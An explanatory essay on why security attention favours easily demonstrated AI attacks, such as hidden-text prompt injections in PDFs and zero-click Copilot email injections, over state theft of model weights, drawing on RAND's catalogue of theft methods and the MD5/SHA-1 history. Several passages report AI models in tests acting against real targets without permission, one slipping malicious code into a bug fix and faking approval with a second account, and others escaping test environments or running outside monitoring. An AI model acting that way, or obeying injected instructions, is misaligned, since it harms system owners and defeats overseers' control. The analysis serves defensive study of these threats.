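# Why security attention tracks demonstrable attacks rather than the most consequential ones

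## What does it mean for security attention to follow demonstrations?

Security attention is the money, staff time, research, press coverage and rule-making that people devote to a threat. No organisation has enough of it to cover every way of attacking a computer system, so some threats get more than others. By one account, people favour attacks that somebody has shown to work, and give less attention to rarer attacks that would do far more harm. In artificial intelligence, for example, anyone with a chatbot and a doctored document can repeat a prompt injection, whereas a foreign intelligence service that copies the inner workings of an AI model will try to leave no trace.

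*The Attack That Arrived as a Footnote* (Howard, 2026) describes a harmless prompt injection. Howard wrote an algebra quiz with five questions and an optional challenge, then made two PDF files of it that looked identical on the page. One had extra material in its text layer, readable by software but invisible to a human reader, including a sixth problem, t² − 11t + 24 = 0, and a request for a cryptographic signature. Howard gave each file to two AI assistants, Claude and Codex, and asked for a worked answer sheet. With the clean file, both answered only the printed questions. With the altered file, both also solved the sixth problem correctly, though they noted that it was missing from the printed page and did not provide the signature. Howard ran each combination only once, so the results don't establish a failure rate, but a reader can repeat the test in a few minutes with a similar pair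 of files.

The same trick can be used to steal email data. *ReLeak* (Simonovich, 2026), a post published by the security company Cato Networks on December 3, 2026, described three ways to do this through Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant built into Word, Outlook and Teams. According to Pixel Magazine's *Três ataques zero-click ao Microsoft 365 Copilot já foram corrigidos* (2026), in all three the attacker sends an email with hidden instructions for Copilot. The victim doesn't have to open the email or click on anything. When the victim later makes an ordinary request, Copilot searches the mailbox, finds the hidden instructions and follows them too. Microsoft had already released fixes in September and November. A related earlier flaw, EchoLeak, has its own number in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities, and the programmer Simon Willison noted in June 2025 that similar attacks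 had already turned up in a dozen products.

A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training, and anyone who copies them can run the model. Mehta, in *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*, notes that thieves could take them over a network or through physical access to the machines. The day after the ReLeak post, the Financial Times reported that security reviews had placed OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the leading frontier labs (the companies that train the most capable models), at or below the third of five levels on a scale from the research institute RAND. Security at that level is too weak to stop a capable state. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*, adds that Anthropic disputed how the Financial Times characterised the reviews, saying that RAND had carried them out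 without access to Anthropic's internal systems, and that Reuters could not verify the report. Outsiders can check a prompt injection themselves, but they have to decide whose account to believe about the safety of the weights.

### The basic terms

A demonstrable attack is one that its finder can easily and repeatedly show to work to people who were not there. The finder usually does this with a proof of concept, which is working code or a list of steps that shows how to exploit a flaw. Howard's doctored quiz is one example. Prompt injections and jailbreaks, two kinds of attack on language models, fit the definition especially well. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in material that a model reads, and the model follows them against its user's wishes. In a jailbreak, the user is the attacker and enters a prompt that makes the model give answers its developer trained it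 to refuse. The proof of concept for a jailbreak may be only a paragraph of text that others can paste in.

A zero-day is a software flaw that is unknown to those who could fix it. Its holder has good reason to keep it secret, since the software's maker will repair the flaw on learning of it. A zero-day can therefore work every time without anyone outside a small group seeing it. Zero-days matter here because state attackers (intelligence services, military units and groups working for them) can afford to find or buy several and use them in a chain. According to Faisal, Anthropic's August 2026 risk report described state attackers with new zero-day chains as "out of scope" for the company's current safeguards.

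The consequence of an attack is the total harm it would do if it succeeded, including harm to those outside the firm that was attacked. Faisal reports that on December 2, 2026, the US National Security Agency warned that undisclosed discoveries by leading AI companies threaten the encryption that protects much of the world's data. A spy who stole those discoveries could harm people who have never dealt with the company that made them.

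An attack that is easy to demonstrate can still do serious harm. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, a post by Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), calls language models "inherently confusable" and reasons that a prompt injection can be as harmful as the worst an attacker could do with direct access to the model's tools. An injected instruction might add a problem to an algebra quiz if the assistant can only write an answer sheet, but it may expose the contents of a mailbox if the assistant can search one. SQL injection is a much older attack in which someone types database commands into a web form and the database carries them out. Computer Weekly's *NCSC warns of confusion over true nature of AI prompt injection* sums up the agency's view that prompt injection may turn out to be worse than SQL injection and harder to counteract.

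Analysts compare frequent and rare threats by expected loss, which is the probability of an event in a given period multiplied by the harm it would do. A 10% chance of losing $1,000 this year is an expected loss of $100. For events that happen many times a year, analysts use the expected number of events instead of the probability.

### Three claims that people run together

People who complain that security attention follows demonstrations usually also claim that this takes attention away from graver threats and that the result is a mistake. Someone can accept that attention follows demonstrations and still reject both of the other claims, each of which needs its own evidence.

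Testing whether attention follows demonstrations requires a measure of attention, such as spending or hours worked, and a comparison between threats that are about equally likely and harmful but differ in how easy they are to demonstrate. Demonstrations alone do not settle the question. *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) reports that four research teams broke AI agents, models that take actions for a user, in four different ways within ten days in July 2026. This is good evidence of how some researchers spend their time, but weaker evidence about attention as a whole, because people who defend against spies publish little of what they do and a count of publications will miss them.

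A rival explanation is that attention follows the attacks criminals use. Mascellino (2026), in *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails*, reports that the security company Barracuda found phishing emails designed to manipulate AI assistants as well as the people reading them. A firm that spends money on prompt injection because of such emails is responding to crime, and might well do so even if no researcher had ever published a demonstration. To tell the two explanations apart, we would need to look at attacks that researchers have demonstrated but criminals have not used, or attacks that criminals use widely but nobody has publicly demonstrated.

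If security attention follows demonstrations, defences against graver threats suffer only if those threats would otherwise have received that attention. That may be true when one team with a fixed budget handles everything. It is less clear when different people filter Copilot's email and guard data centres, and a vivid demonstration may also persuade a board to increase the whole security budget. Labs do give state theft some attention. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) describes OpenAI and Anthropic recruiting from the intelligence agencies to counter foreign spies. But the hiring doesn't show how much more the labs would have done about state theft if they had fewer prompt injections to worry about, which we would need to know to judge whether demonstrations divert attention from it.

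Weak protection against states may also have a cause unrelated to demonstrations. According to Mehta, Brianna Rosen, a former White House official who has studied security at both companies, says better protection would require isolating systems from outside networks, controlling suppliers more tightly, and reducing employees' access. These measures could slow the development of new models, which might be enough to keep a lab from adopting them.

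The result is a mistake only if moving some attention from one threat to another would lower the total harm. Judging that requires knowing the likelihood and consequences of each threat, and having some idea of how much protection the next dollar buys. Faisal reports that Anne Neuberger, a former US deputy national security adviser, thinks the labs' security budgets do not match their own warnings about risk and that the labs should have to do more. This is an informed judgement that the labs spend too little overall, but it doesn't show that they spend too much on prompt injection, since they could be spending too little on that as well.

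### An invented example with two threats

The two threats below and their figures are invented to illustrate the arithmetic behind the worry. The harm in each case is to society, and the firm itself would bear only part of it.

| | Threat A: account hijacks | Threat B: theft of model weights |
|---|---|---|
| How often | 200 a year | 2% chance each year |
| Harm each time | $50,000 | $50 billion |
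| Expected loss per year | $10 million | $1 billion |
| Most likely number of reports in five years | 1,000 | 0 |

By expected loss, Threat B is 100 times as large as Threat A. The incident reports give the opposite impression. Threat A produces 200 of them a year, each with a victim and a sum of money attached. Threat B has a 98% chance of producing nothing in any one year, and if the years are independent of one another, the chance of nothing in five years is

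0.98 × 0.98 × 0.98 × 0.98 × 0.98 = 0.98⁵ ≈ 0.90.

Suppose a security team learns only from incidents and estimates the annual loss from each threat by averaging its losses over five years. For Threat A it gets $10 million a year, which is right. For Threat B it gets zero nine times out of ten, and so ranks the two threats the wrong way round. In the remaining one case in ten, at least one theft has happened, and the estimate is at least $10 billion a year, which is at least ten times too high. The team then ranks the threats correctly, but only after the catastrophe. No five-year record could give it the true figure, and waiting a little longer wouldn't help much, because it would take 35 years before a theft was more likely than not to have occurred.

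The calculation assumes that the lab notices a theft when it happens. A careful thief copies the weights, so nothing goes missing. If the lab detected only half of thefts, the yearly chance of a report would fall to 1%, and the chance of five years without a report would rise to about 95%.

Nobody knows that the yearly chance of Threat B is 2%, and for a real threat the whole argument depends on where such a number comes from. In this example, though, the ranking holds even if 2% is much too high. Threat B would match Threat A's $10 million a year only if its yearly chance were as low as 0.02%, or one in 5,000. Five years without a theft would do very little to show which figure is nearer the truth, because the probability of such a record is about 90% if the yearly chance is 2% and about 99.9% if it is 0.02%. A team that began by thinking the two figures equally likely should still give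 the higher one a probability of about 47.5% after those five years. The team's expected loss from weight theft would then be around $480 million a year, nearly fifty times that from the hijacks.

Ranking threats by expected loss is not enough to decide where to spend. Suppose that $1 million a year spent on better log-in checks would prevent half of the hijacks, saving $5 million a year. To do as much good against Threat B, the same $1 million would have to bring the yearly chance of theft down from 2% to 1.99%. Many defences may do this easily. But if an intelligence service can get around whatever an extra million buys, the money does more good against the hijacks, even though weight theft is by far the larger threat.

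## How exposed are frontier model weights to state theft?

Running a copy of a frontier model costs far less than training one, so a state that stole the weights would avoid most of the expense. RAND (2024), in a study of how labs could protect their weights, cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Training also takes huge amounts of text and a long series of improvements in method. According to RAND, a thief with the finished weights needs only computing power and the model's architecture.

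RAND estimated the computing cost at less than half a cent per thousand tokens (the pieces of words that language models read and write), or under $7 for a million words. The architecture, which is the plan of how the numbers in the model fit together, is much smaller than the weights, so an engineer could steal it by memorizing it. RAND thinks a thief might be able to work it out from the weights anyway.

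To use a stolen model on a large scale, a state would need many chips and engineers who can write the software that divides the model's work among the chips. A few hacking teams would need much less. The stolen copy would also fall behind as the lab improved its own version, unless the thieves had the skill to train it further.

Attackers who stole a model's weights would escape some of the lab's safeguards. Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 have identical weights, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a post on the security blog ai.rud.is about the company's assessment of its own risks. Anthropic offers Mythos 5 by invitation only and runs Fable 5 with a wider set of classifiers, which are separate programs that block dangerous requests and answers. Anyone who copied the weights could run them without the classifiers. A stolen copy would keep the refusals the model learned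 in training, but further training can weaken them.

A recent test gives some idea of what a model can do without its usual safeguards. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, ran one challenge 122 times on several models with internet access. ai.rud.is reports that in ten of the runs, the models acted against real targets without permission. In the most serious case, a model hid malicious code inside a genuine bug fix for an open-source project, then used a second account to fake approval for the change. A state with stolen weights could order attacks like this deliberately, with no company monitoring its requests.

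Anthropic also has a stronger model, called Model 2 in its August report, that it keeps for internal use. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, thinks it would be "extremely bad" if someone stole it. Rivals can copy some of a public model's abilities by distillation, which means training their own model on its answers. Just Security describes three Chinese labs using more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts to question Claude. Rivals can't distill a model they can't question, so they would have to steal it to get its abilities. The weights of an older public model may be worth less to a thief, since Lawfare considers freely available models already very useful for some kinds of hacking.

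### Ways to steal the weights

RAND interviewed 32 experts, including national security officials and security staff at frontier labs, and listed 38 ways to steal model weights, sorted into nine groups.

| Kind of attack | Number | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Running unauthorised code | 4 | Exploiting out-of-date software; using zero-days |
| Misusing existing log-ins | 4 | Tricking an employee; cracking a password |
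| Undermining the access control system | 4 | Planting a backdoor in a security product |
| Going around the main security system | 3 | Finding a less secure copy of the weights |
| Attacks specific to AI | 5 | Writing a prompt that makes a system run code; distillation |
| Reaching isolated data or networks | 3 | Wiretaps; reading signals that equipment gives off |
| Physical access | 7 | Planting a device; an armed break-in |
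| Supply chain | 3 | Compromising a supplier's equipment or code |
| Human intelligence | 5 | Bribery; extortion; getting a spy hired |

RAND's list of attacks includes prompt injection only where it makes a system run code, because other prompt injections are less likely to help a thief reach the weights. Security experts are familiar with most of the other attacks on the list, but RAND found that even some senior experts didn't know of certain tools that well-funded states use, or assumed that such tools could not work.

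For each attack, RAND looked for evidence that someone had used it successfully against a real system, and found it for the vast majority. It also accepted an attack if most of the experts who commented on it thought it was new but likely to work, or if several of them testified that it had happened in secret. RAND could therefore include some attacks that nobody has demonstrated publicly, but readers have to take the experts' word for those.

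The variety of attacks makes defence difficult, because protection against one kind may do nothing against another. A lab could fix every flaw in its software and still lose its weights to a bribed engineer. Some attacks are also cheap. RAND mentions a $180 USB cable that can give an attacker full remote control of a device. Heavy spending on security has not always prevented severe breaches. RAND's examples of organisations that suffered them include several US intelligence agencies, Google and Microsoft.

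Analysts often judge how likely an attack is by its price, which RAND warns overstates the cost to a state. Buying or developing a way to run code through a flaw in the Chrome browser might cost $500,000, for example, but a state has often paid for its tools already and can use them many times. States also work on a scale few criminals can match. US spy agencies carried out 231 cyber operations in 2011, and RAND cites a statement by the head of the FBI implying that China has more than 175,000 hackers.

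### Attackers and security levels

RAND divides attackers into five groups by the resources behind an operation:

1. amateurs
2. professionals looking for easy targets
3. criminal gangs and insiders, including disgruntled employees
4. ordinary operations by states with strong hacking abilities
5. top-priority operations by the most capable states

Each group can do everything the groups before it can. The security levels match these groups, so a lab at SL3 should be able to hold off attackers in group 3 but not those in groups 4 and 5.

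To decide what each level should include, RAND asked experts to rate how feasible each of the 38 attacks was for each group, from 1 (low) to 5 (high). It then generally placed the defence against an attack in the lowest level whose attackers scored above 1 for that attack. Eight attacks scored 1 for groups 1 to 3 but above 1 for at least one of the state groups. A lab could therefore reach SL3 without adding a specific defence against any of those eight.

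The scores are for attacks on an average technology company with only basic security, so a frontier lab with better defences should be harder to rob than they indicate. An attack also counts as successful if it brings the thief closer to the weights, even when several more steps remain. The scores therefore don't measure a state's chance of getting the weights from a real lab.

On the other hand, each score is for a single operation, and a state can try again. Suppose each attempt on a lab had a 10% chance of success and the attempts were independent. The chance that at least one of ten would succeed is then

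1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.65.

In practice the attempts would not be independent, because a lab that caught one might strengthen its defences against the next. But a lab learns nothing from a failed attempt it doesn't notice, and the attacker may learn a good deal from it.

The experts agreed much less about states, the attackers who could do the most harm, than about groups 1 to 3. They also agreed less about physical break-ins, supply chains and spies than about ordinary hacking. They differed especially over whether attackers could get zero-days in bulk and whether they could extract secrets from the signals that equipment gives off. RAND thinks its estimates for states are more likely to be too low than too high, partly because states probably have methods that outside experts don't know about.

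In 2024 RAND warned that if AI improved quickly, labs would need to start investing in security at once, and much more heavily than they seemed likely to. Money may not be enough, because even a lab that hires former intelligence officers cannot collect intelligence on foreign hacking units the way a government can. Mehta reports that Brianna Rosen, a former White House official, wants the US government to give labs classified assessments of the threats they face and access to specialists.

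### Where OpenAI and Anthropic stand

Faisal reports that the ratings the Financial Times published on December 4, 2026 came from two unnamed people familiar with the reviews. Rosen, who spoke on the record, said that OpenAI and Anthropic were "not even fully at Rand SL-3". Accounts of the story differ on whether the labs were "below" SL3 or "at or just below" it. This difference matters little for theft by a state but more for theft by criminals, since a lab that falls short of SL3 might also lose its weights to a well-organised gang.

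Anthropic objects that RAND assessed it without access to its internal systems. That is a good reason to treat the rating as uncertain, but it doesn't show that the rating was too harsh, because an outside reviewer can miss weaknesses as well as unadvertised defences. Whatever the correct rating, Anthropic has reported, as the reviewers did, that its defences would not reliably stop a capable state.

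Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in February, says the company's protections for its most capable models are meant to stop most thieves, including criminal gangs, corporate spies and politically motivated hackers. They are not meant to stop insiders with lasting access to the systems that process the weights, about ten non-state groups with state-level resources, or state programmes that single out Anthropic. Anthropic calls these protections ASL-3, a term from its own safety policy that is not equivalent to RAND's SL3.

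The August report kept these limits and added that no frontier developer, including Anthropic, currently meets the higher standard of stopping such attackers. If so, OpenAI and Google DeepMind are also exposed to theft by states. The statement is a useful admission about Anthropic but weaker evidence about its competitors, whose internal systems Anthropic presumably cannot inspect.

The February report describes ten of the controls that protect the weights. One limits how fast data can leave sensitive systems. Frontier models take up terabytes of storage, so a limit can give security staff much more time to notice a theft. Copying two terabytes would take about four and a half hours at one gigabit per second, but more than 18 days at ten megabits per second. These speeds are only illustrative; Anthropic does not publish its limits. Another control requires a second employee to approve any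 request for access to the weights. Staff devices run only approved software, employees log in with physical security keys, and privileged cloud accounts require a new log-in every hour. Anthropic also rejects sensitive operations from unapproved network locations, so that stolen log-in details are of little use on an attacker's own machines.

These measures would cause most thieves a lot of trouble, but a state has more ways around them. It could recruit both the employee who requests access and the colleague who approves it, or use a zero-day in the software that enforces the limits. Outsiders also cannot judge how well the controls work in practice. According to ai.rud.is, the August report also lists ten controls, but Anthropic withheld its caveats on six of them and did not reveal which six.

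Labs also depend on the companies whose computers they rent. The post *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* argues that a lab's weights are at most as secure as its computing providers. According to the post, Anthropic had committed to withstanding corporate espionage teams at the companies that host its weights, but probably could not. Anthropic's February definition of out-of-scope insiders, taken literally, might cover some of those companies' staff. In that case, Anthropic could meet its standard even if it had no good defence against those staff.

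Anthropic expects weight theft to become harder to prevent, for three reasons described by ai.rud.is. As the company adds computing power from more providers, some less secure than others, attackers have more places to try. AI models are also improving faster than defences, which makes attackers more capable. And when a lab makes it harder to distil its models or misuse them through ordinary accounts, stealing the weights becomes more attractive by comparison. If that is right, successful defences against these more visible attacks could make weight theft more likely.

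Commercial pressure makes it harder for labs to respond. Transformer's *America's sloppiness could boost China's AI race* reports that when Anthropic weakened its safety commitments, it acknowledged that competition was pushing safety and security measures aside. A lab that isolates its systems while its rivals do not may fall behind, and the public would still be at risk from the rivals' weaker security.

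### The public record of theft

According to RAND, at least one leading model, and arguably a second, has permanently escaped its developer's control. Meta's language model LLaMA appeared online in March 2023, and a model from the French company Mistral, close to GPT-4 in performance, followed in January 2024. These leaks became known because the models were posted on the public internet, which a spy would have no reason to do.

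Insiders have taken other secrets. In March 2024 US prosecutors charged Linwei Ding, a Google engineer, with stealing trade secrets about the chips and software in the company's AI data centres while secretly working with Chinese companies, and a jury convicted Ding in January 2026. The files could have helped someone build the computers to run model weights, though the case did not concern the weights themselves. According to the indictment, Ding began uploading files to a personal account in May 2022, and Google discovered the uploads only around the end of 2023.

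The New York Times reported in July 2024 that a hacker had entered OpenAI's internal messaging system in early 2023 and taken details of its technology from employees' discussions, but had not reached the systems where the company builds its models. Executives told the staff and the board but not the public, because they believed the hacker was a private individual with no ties to a foreign government. More recently, bug hunters in an authorised programme used Claude to break into ChatGPT (Rao, 2026, *AI cybersecurity risks explode as Claude used to break into ChatGPT*).

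In another case, outsiders used a model without obtaining its weights. A few contractors at companies that label data for Anthropic exploited a flaw to obtain an API key, a code that lets software send requests to a model. The key gave them access to Mythos Preview, then among Anthropic's most capable models, for about two weeks. Anthropic cut off the access within 90 minutes of learning about it from an outside tip, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

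None of these cases is a confirmed theft of frontier weights by a state. This is little reassurance, because there are good reasons to think such thefts don't usually come to light. RAND notes that most advanced intruders stay in a system for years before anyone discovers them. Many of the national security experts it interviewed said that the vast majority of the top-level state attacks they knew about had never become public. A lab that discovered a theft might also keep it quiet, to protect its reputation or because a government had asked it to.

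Copying is also hard to notice because, unlike deletion, it leaves the original files in place. In another incident from Anthropic's August report, an employee's AI agents were running outside the company's monitoring, on a cluster of computers with very sensitive resources, when one of them deleted a large number of jobs. According to ai.rud.is, the company found out about the agents because of the deletion.

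The theft might still be discovered later if the stolen model appeared in a public product and answered questions in a recognisable way, or if a defector revealed the operation. But a state that wanted the model for its own hackers or weapons researchers could keep it on private machines and tell very few people.

Some invented figures show how much the lack of known cases should count. Suppose someone thinks there is a 20% chance that a state has already copied a particular lab's weights, and then learns that no such theft has become public. If 90% of such thefts become public, the chance should fall to

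(0.2 × 0.1) ÷ (0.2 × 0.1 + 0.8) ≈ 2%.

If only 10% become public, it should fall to

(0.2 × 0.9) ÷ (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8) ≈ 18%.

The lack of known cases lowers the estimate either way, so it is never evidence that a theft has happened. But if most thefts stay secret, it lowers the estimate very little, and the result depends almost entirely on whether the initial 20% was reasonable. People have to judge that from indirect evidence, such as what states have done to other well-defended targets and how good the lab's defences are.

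## Does attention in practice follow demonstrated attacks?

The history of the hash functions MD5 and SHA-1 is a good test of whether attention follows demonstrations. Cryptographers published a mathematical weakness in each one years before anyone publicly exploited it, so we can see who acted on the mathematics and who waited for an attack.

### MD5 and SHA-1

A hash function turns a file of any length into a short string of fixed length, which serves as the file's fingerprint. There are more possible files than fingerprints, so some files must share one. Cryptographers call two files with the same fingerprint a collision, and a good hash function makes collisions too hard to find in practice. The hash function MD5 produces 128-bit fingerprints, so finding a collision by trial and error takes about 2⁶⁴ attempts. For SHA-1, which produces 160-bit fingerprints, it takes about 2⁸⁰.

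Secure websites used to depend on both functions. When a browser connects to a bank, the bank's site presents a certificate signed by a certificate authority, a company that checks who runs the site. The authority signs only the certificate's hash, so its signature is also valid on any other certificate with the same hash. An attacker could therefore ask an authority to sign a harmless certificate, then copy the signature onto a dangerous one.

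*MD5 considered harmful today* (Sotirov, Stevens and colleagues, 2008) describes how this became possible. Two cryptographers presented an MD5 collision in 2004. In 2005 researchers made a pair of certificates with the same hash, but both named the same owner, which limited the possible abuse. By 2007 Stevens could make such a pair for two different owners. An attacker would still have needed to predict the serial number and times that a real authority would put on a certificate, which people thought would be hard.

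In 2008 Sotirov and colleagues looked for certificate authorities that still used MD5. They collected about 30,000 certificates from authorities that Firefox trusted. About 9,000 had MD5 signatures, and one brand, RapidSSL, had issued 97% of those. RapidSSL numbered its certificates in sequence and issued each one exactly six seconds after the customer clicked the last button, so the team could predict both the number and the time. They computed the collision with the help of 200 PlayStation 3 consoles. Their first three attempts failed because of bad timing, but the fourth worked. They spent $657 on certificates in all.

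Every common browser would have accepted the forged certificate as belonging to a genuine certificate authority, which would have let the team impersonate any website. To prevent abuse, the team gave it validity dates in August 2004, so it had already expired. Readers could test it by setting back their computers' clocks. The team announced the forgery on December 30, 2008, and by the next day VeriSign, which owned RapidSSL, had stopped using MD5 for that brand.

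MD5 was just as weak on December 29 as on December 31, so the timing is good evidence that the demonstration changed VeriSign's behaviour. The change may have been small, since VeriSign said it was already on a path to drop MD5 from all its website certificates by the end of January 2009. Most other authorities had stopped using MD5 before the forgery, presumably because of the published mathematics.

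Even a public demonstration did not end the use of MD5. In 2012 researchers discovered Flame, spyware that most analysts attribute to a state. Its makers had used an MD5 collision to forge a Microsoft certificate, so that Flame could spread by posing as a Windows update. Microsoft had published a warning about MD5 the day after the 2008 announcement, but one of its own licensing services was still using it. The company revoked the certificates involved within about a week of Flame's exposure. Stevens examined the forgery and found that Flame's makers had used an unpublished collision method.

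SHA-1 declined more slowly. Cryptographers showed in 2005 that finding a collision would take less work than trial and error, although nobody had yet produced one. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which sets technical standards for the US government, deprecated SHA-1 for government use in 2010. In 2011, an industry group of browser makers and certificate authorities recommended moving away from it. According to Chromium Blog's *Gradually Sunsetting SHA-1* (2014), Google's Chrome would start showing warnings that November for sites with long-lasting SHA-1 certificates, and the warnings would become more severe with each new version. Chrome stopped accepting SHA-1 certificates from public authorities in January 2017. A month later, Google and the Dutch research institute CWI published the first SHA-1 collision, two different PDF files with the same hash.

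| Who acted | Hash function | When | Before or after a public attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most certificate authorities | MD5 | By 2008 | Before |
| RapidSSL | MD5 | December 2008 | One day after the forged certificate |
| Microsoft's licensing service | MD5 | June 2012 | After Flame, and over three years after the forged certificate |
| NIST | SHA-1 | 2010 | Seven years before |
| Chrome | SHA-1 | 2014 to January 2017 | One month before the collision was public |
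| Git, a tool for tracking changes to code | SHA-1 | May 2017 | Three months after; it added a check for collisions |

Chrome's developers acted against SHA-1 before anyone had demonstrated an attack on it. They wrote on the Chromium Blog that the same type of weakness had already led to a practical attack on MD5, and that the web should stop using SHA-1 before this happened again. A demonstrated attack on one system can therefore draw attention to a similar system that nobody has attacked yet.

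The post also gives a reason for delay that has little to do with how people judge threats. When Chrome disabled MD5, some schools and businesses had trouble because their network software still relied on it. Dropping an old hash function causes immediate, certain disruption, so even people who believe the mathematics may put off the change.

### Research papers and practitioners' worries

Academic attention is easier to measure than spending, because researchers publish their work. *AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research* (Zhang, 2026) classified the papers cited by 16 academic reviews of AI security. A paper counted as attack research if its main contribution was to find or improve a way of exploiting a weakness, and as defence research if it helped to prevent, detect or limit such attacks. After removing duplicates, Zhang counted 644 attack papers and 518 defence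 papers, a ratio of 1.24 to 1.

The imbalance was much larger in security journals and conferences, where Zhang counted 189 attack papers and 90 defence papers, a ratio of 2.10 to 1. In AI venues the numbers were nearly equal, at 332 and 297. Two of the largest AI conferences, NeurIPS and ICML, published more defence papers than attack papers.

Zhang also looked at 21 other surveys and could calculate a ratio for 15 of them, with an average of 2.15 attack papers per defence paper. That average gives short and long surveys equal weight. Adding up the papers in all 21 gives a ratio of about 1.6. The ratio also depends on which surveys are included. One survey of attacks on models whose inner workings are hidden from the attacker cited 34 attack papers for every defence paper, while surveys of particular defences cited more defence papers than attack papers.

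Part of Zhang's explanation is that researchers can publish an attack that works once, on one version of a model, whereas reviewers expect a defence to hold across many models and against attackers who adapt to it. This fits the idea that demonstrations attract attention. But companies have little reason to publish their defences, so the work may be more evenly split between attacks and defences than the published papers are.

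These counts compare attack papers with defence papers and don't separate small harms from large ones. A paper on stealing a model counts as an attack paper, just like a paper on fooling an image classifier. One of the 16 reviews covered ways to copy a neural network by measuring physical signals from the hardware that runs it, and it cited more than four attack papers for every defence paper. So researchers do study some forms of model theft, at least those they can stage in a laboratory with ordinary equipment.

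Research on adversarial examples is better evidence that academic attention can follow demonstrated attacks even when criminals don't use them. An adversarial example is an input, such as a photograph, with small changes that make a model misclassify it. Lukošiūtė and Swanda (2025), in *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk*, used a keyword search to estimate that more than 7,700 papers citing an early study dealt with adversarial examples in image classification. Yet they found no documented case of an attacker using the mathematical technique at the centre of this research to harm a working system. People who wanted to fool a camera usually did something simpler, such as wearing a mask.

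All those papers are hard to explain as a response to crime. Lukošiūtė and Swanda acknowledge that some of the researchers may not have been trying to reduce crime. An image that a person sees as a cat and a model labels a dog raises an interesting scientific question about how the model works, even if no criminal ever uses such an image.

The people who build machine learning systems seem to worry about different attacks than the ones researchers study most. Appel (2025), in *Expanding ML-Documentation Standards For Better Security*, reviewed earlier studies and reported that most research on attacks dealt with evasion, which means altering a model's input to get a wrong answer, as in adversarial examples. Practitioners worried most about poisoning, in which an attacker corrupts the training data, and about model theft. If their worries simply followed the number of published demonstrations,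 evasion should have come first.

However, practitioners' worries are a poor guide to the size of each threat. In one interview study that Appel cites, almost two thirds of participants rated security as important or very important, but 24% had not heard of any of the four common types of attack the interviewers mentioned. Model theft in such studies can also mean copying a model by querying it, so a practitioner who worries about theft may not be thinking of a state attacker stealing the weights. Practitioners can also worry more about theft than about other threats and still spend their time on those other threats.

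### Distillation and the test incidents of 2026

In September 2026 the US National Security Agency (NSA), the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA accused six Chinese companies of distilling American AI models. Their advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), named DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. The agencies said the companies had extracted billions of tokens through millions of requests since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. For several of the companies, the advisory listed the American models they had copied from and the skills they had wanted to copy.

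A company that distils a model has to send it questions, and the lab can record every one, whereas a thief who has copied the weights never needs to contact the lab again. The agencies advised labs to look for signs of distillation such as new accounts that immediately use as much as they can, or subscriptions with far more traffic than one customer would normally produce. Distillers try to hide by spreading requests over many accounts and providers, but each request still has to reach the model.

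The advisory therefore fits a slightly broader claim, that attention follows attacks that leave evidence, whether or not a researcher has demonstrated them. The support is weak because distillation was already happening on a large scale, which is a good reason to warn about it. The same agencies may also have warned the labs about weight theft in classified briefings, which outsiders can't count.

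Anthropic's response to a series of accidents that summer is better evidence. On July 30, 2026, the company reported three incidents in which its models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during security tests. On August 4, the UK AI Security Institute reported another, from the test described in the previous section. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on August 31, lists what the company changed in the month after its first report.

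Anthropic paused outside security tests of its unreleased models, and briefly paused its own. It built a monitor that blocks a model's attempts to escape from a test environment and alerts a human. It also stopped some of its riskier training for several weeks, and had not restarted all of it by the end of August. It required outside organisations that test unreleased models with weaker safeguards to commit to new rules, including no internet access by default, a check of the test environment before each evaluation, and monitoring during it.

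Anthropic started looking for such incidents only after OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a sealed test environment. Anthropic then discovered accidents of its own and changed its practices within weeks. Before July, it had mostly reviewed samples of test transcripts after the fact, although it had watched some of the riskiest tests as they happened.

But the same post describes a large security effort that began before any of these incidents became known. In early April, Anthropic moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and its product teams stopped developing most new features. The company had concluded that its exposure was growing faster than its defences, partly because its Mythos model was capable enough to attract well-resourced attackers. It reduced the number of accounts with standing access to systems that hold model weights,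 and set its computing clusters to block outgoing traffic by default.

This was expensive work against a kind of theft that nobody had publicly demonstrated. Anthropic's account of its own foresight deserves some caution, but the company also admits that the effort overlooked evaluations, especially those run by outsiders. Weight theft, which security staff had long discussed, received attention in advance, while accidents during outside tests received it only after they happened, even though a simple mistake in setting up a test was enough to cause them.

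### What security companies report

Security companies' public reports suggest that attention does not always go to attacks that anyone can easily repeat. For *A tale of two cybers*, Maschmeyer, Deibert and Lindsay collected 629 public reports by commercial security firms and 71 by independent research centres, from 2009 to 2018. All of the reports dealt with attacks on chosen targets, such as spying on a particular ministry or journalist.

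Only 82 of the commercial reports (13%) discussed threats to civil society, which includes activists, journalists and charities, and only 22 made those threats their main subject. The study argues that firms publish these reports largely as advertising. They prefer to cover attacks with a new technique, a prominent victim and a prominent attacker, because these show the firm's skill to customers who can pay. An ordinary phishing attack that compromises a charity's email has few of these features.

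Without knowing how often attackers target civil society, we can't tell whether 13% is too low. The study partly addresses this by looking at one group of Russian military hackers, known as APT28. Civil society made up 21% of the targets in one of the group's phishing campaigns and, according to a commercial firm, 36% in another. Yet only 15 of the 57 commercial reports on APT28 mentioned civil society, and only two made it a priority. This is better evidence of selection than the 13% figure, because all 57 reports are about the same attacker.

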